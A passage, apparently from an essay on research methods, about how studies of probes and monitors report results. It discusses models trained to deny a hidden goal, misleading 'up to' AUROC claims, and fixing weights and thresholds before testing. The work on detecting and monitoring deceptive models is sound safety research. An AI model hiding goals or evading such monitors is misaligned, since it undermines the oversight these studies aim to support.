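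Separate results also make it easy to quote the best one, and this happens. In their abstract, Hollinsworth and colleagues write that probes can identify a model's hidden goal with an AUROC of "up to 99.7%". They tested eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, and the AUROCs ranged from 63% to 99.7% with a median of 90.8%. The top figure is for the one model they trained themselves for the study. A baseline without a probe, which compares how likely the model is to admit or deny that it lied, had a median of 91.3%. (They argue that the model with the lowest score may not believe it has the hidden goal. With an example of the hidden behaviour in its context, the AUROC rose to 93%.)

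Leaving out the separate results would not have prevented the quotation. The researchers would still have known their best result, and readers would have had no way to put it in context. A better safeguard is to require anyone who quotes one concept's score to also give the headline score and the number of concepts tested. The highest of eight scores tends to be too high for the same reason that the lowest tends to be too low, so "up to" is a poor summary even when nobody intends to mislead.

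### Fixing the headline score before testing

The headline score and the list of concepts guard against selective reporting only if the researcher chose both before seeing the results. A short dated plan lets readers check this. It should state the list of concepts, their weights, the measure, the rule for setting the threshold, and what happens if a concept yields too few examples.

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the original weight led to very high miss rates. The change moved each probe's threshold.

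| Weight on missed attacks | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88% | 1.32% |
| 5 | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The probe has a lower test error than the language model with the first weight but a higher one with the second. The researchers had a sensible reason for changing the weight, and the change didn't favour their own probe. They also publish both sets of results, so readers can see that the order of the two classifiers depends on the weight and decide which weight suits them.

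A plan shouldn't stop researchers from learning from the data. Abbasi and colleagues had registered a comparison between a language-model monitor and a text classifier, but the classifier flagged nothing on AgentDojo at its planned threshold. They substituted a version trained on AgentDojo and stated that they had added the comparison after registration. They had also predicted that the upper limit on the monitor's precision at 2% prevalence would be below 0.5 on both benchmarks, and they report that this was true with one underlying language model but not with the other.

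A report should also state how the probe was chosen. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* chooses its probe by mean AUROC on development datasets that are separate from the test datasets. Another type of probe scored slightly higher on the test datasets, and the paper reports this but keeps its original choice. It also reports that the chosen probe detects 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model baseline.
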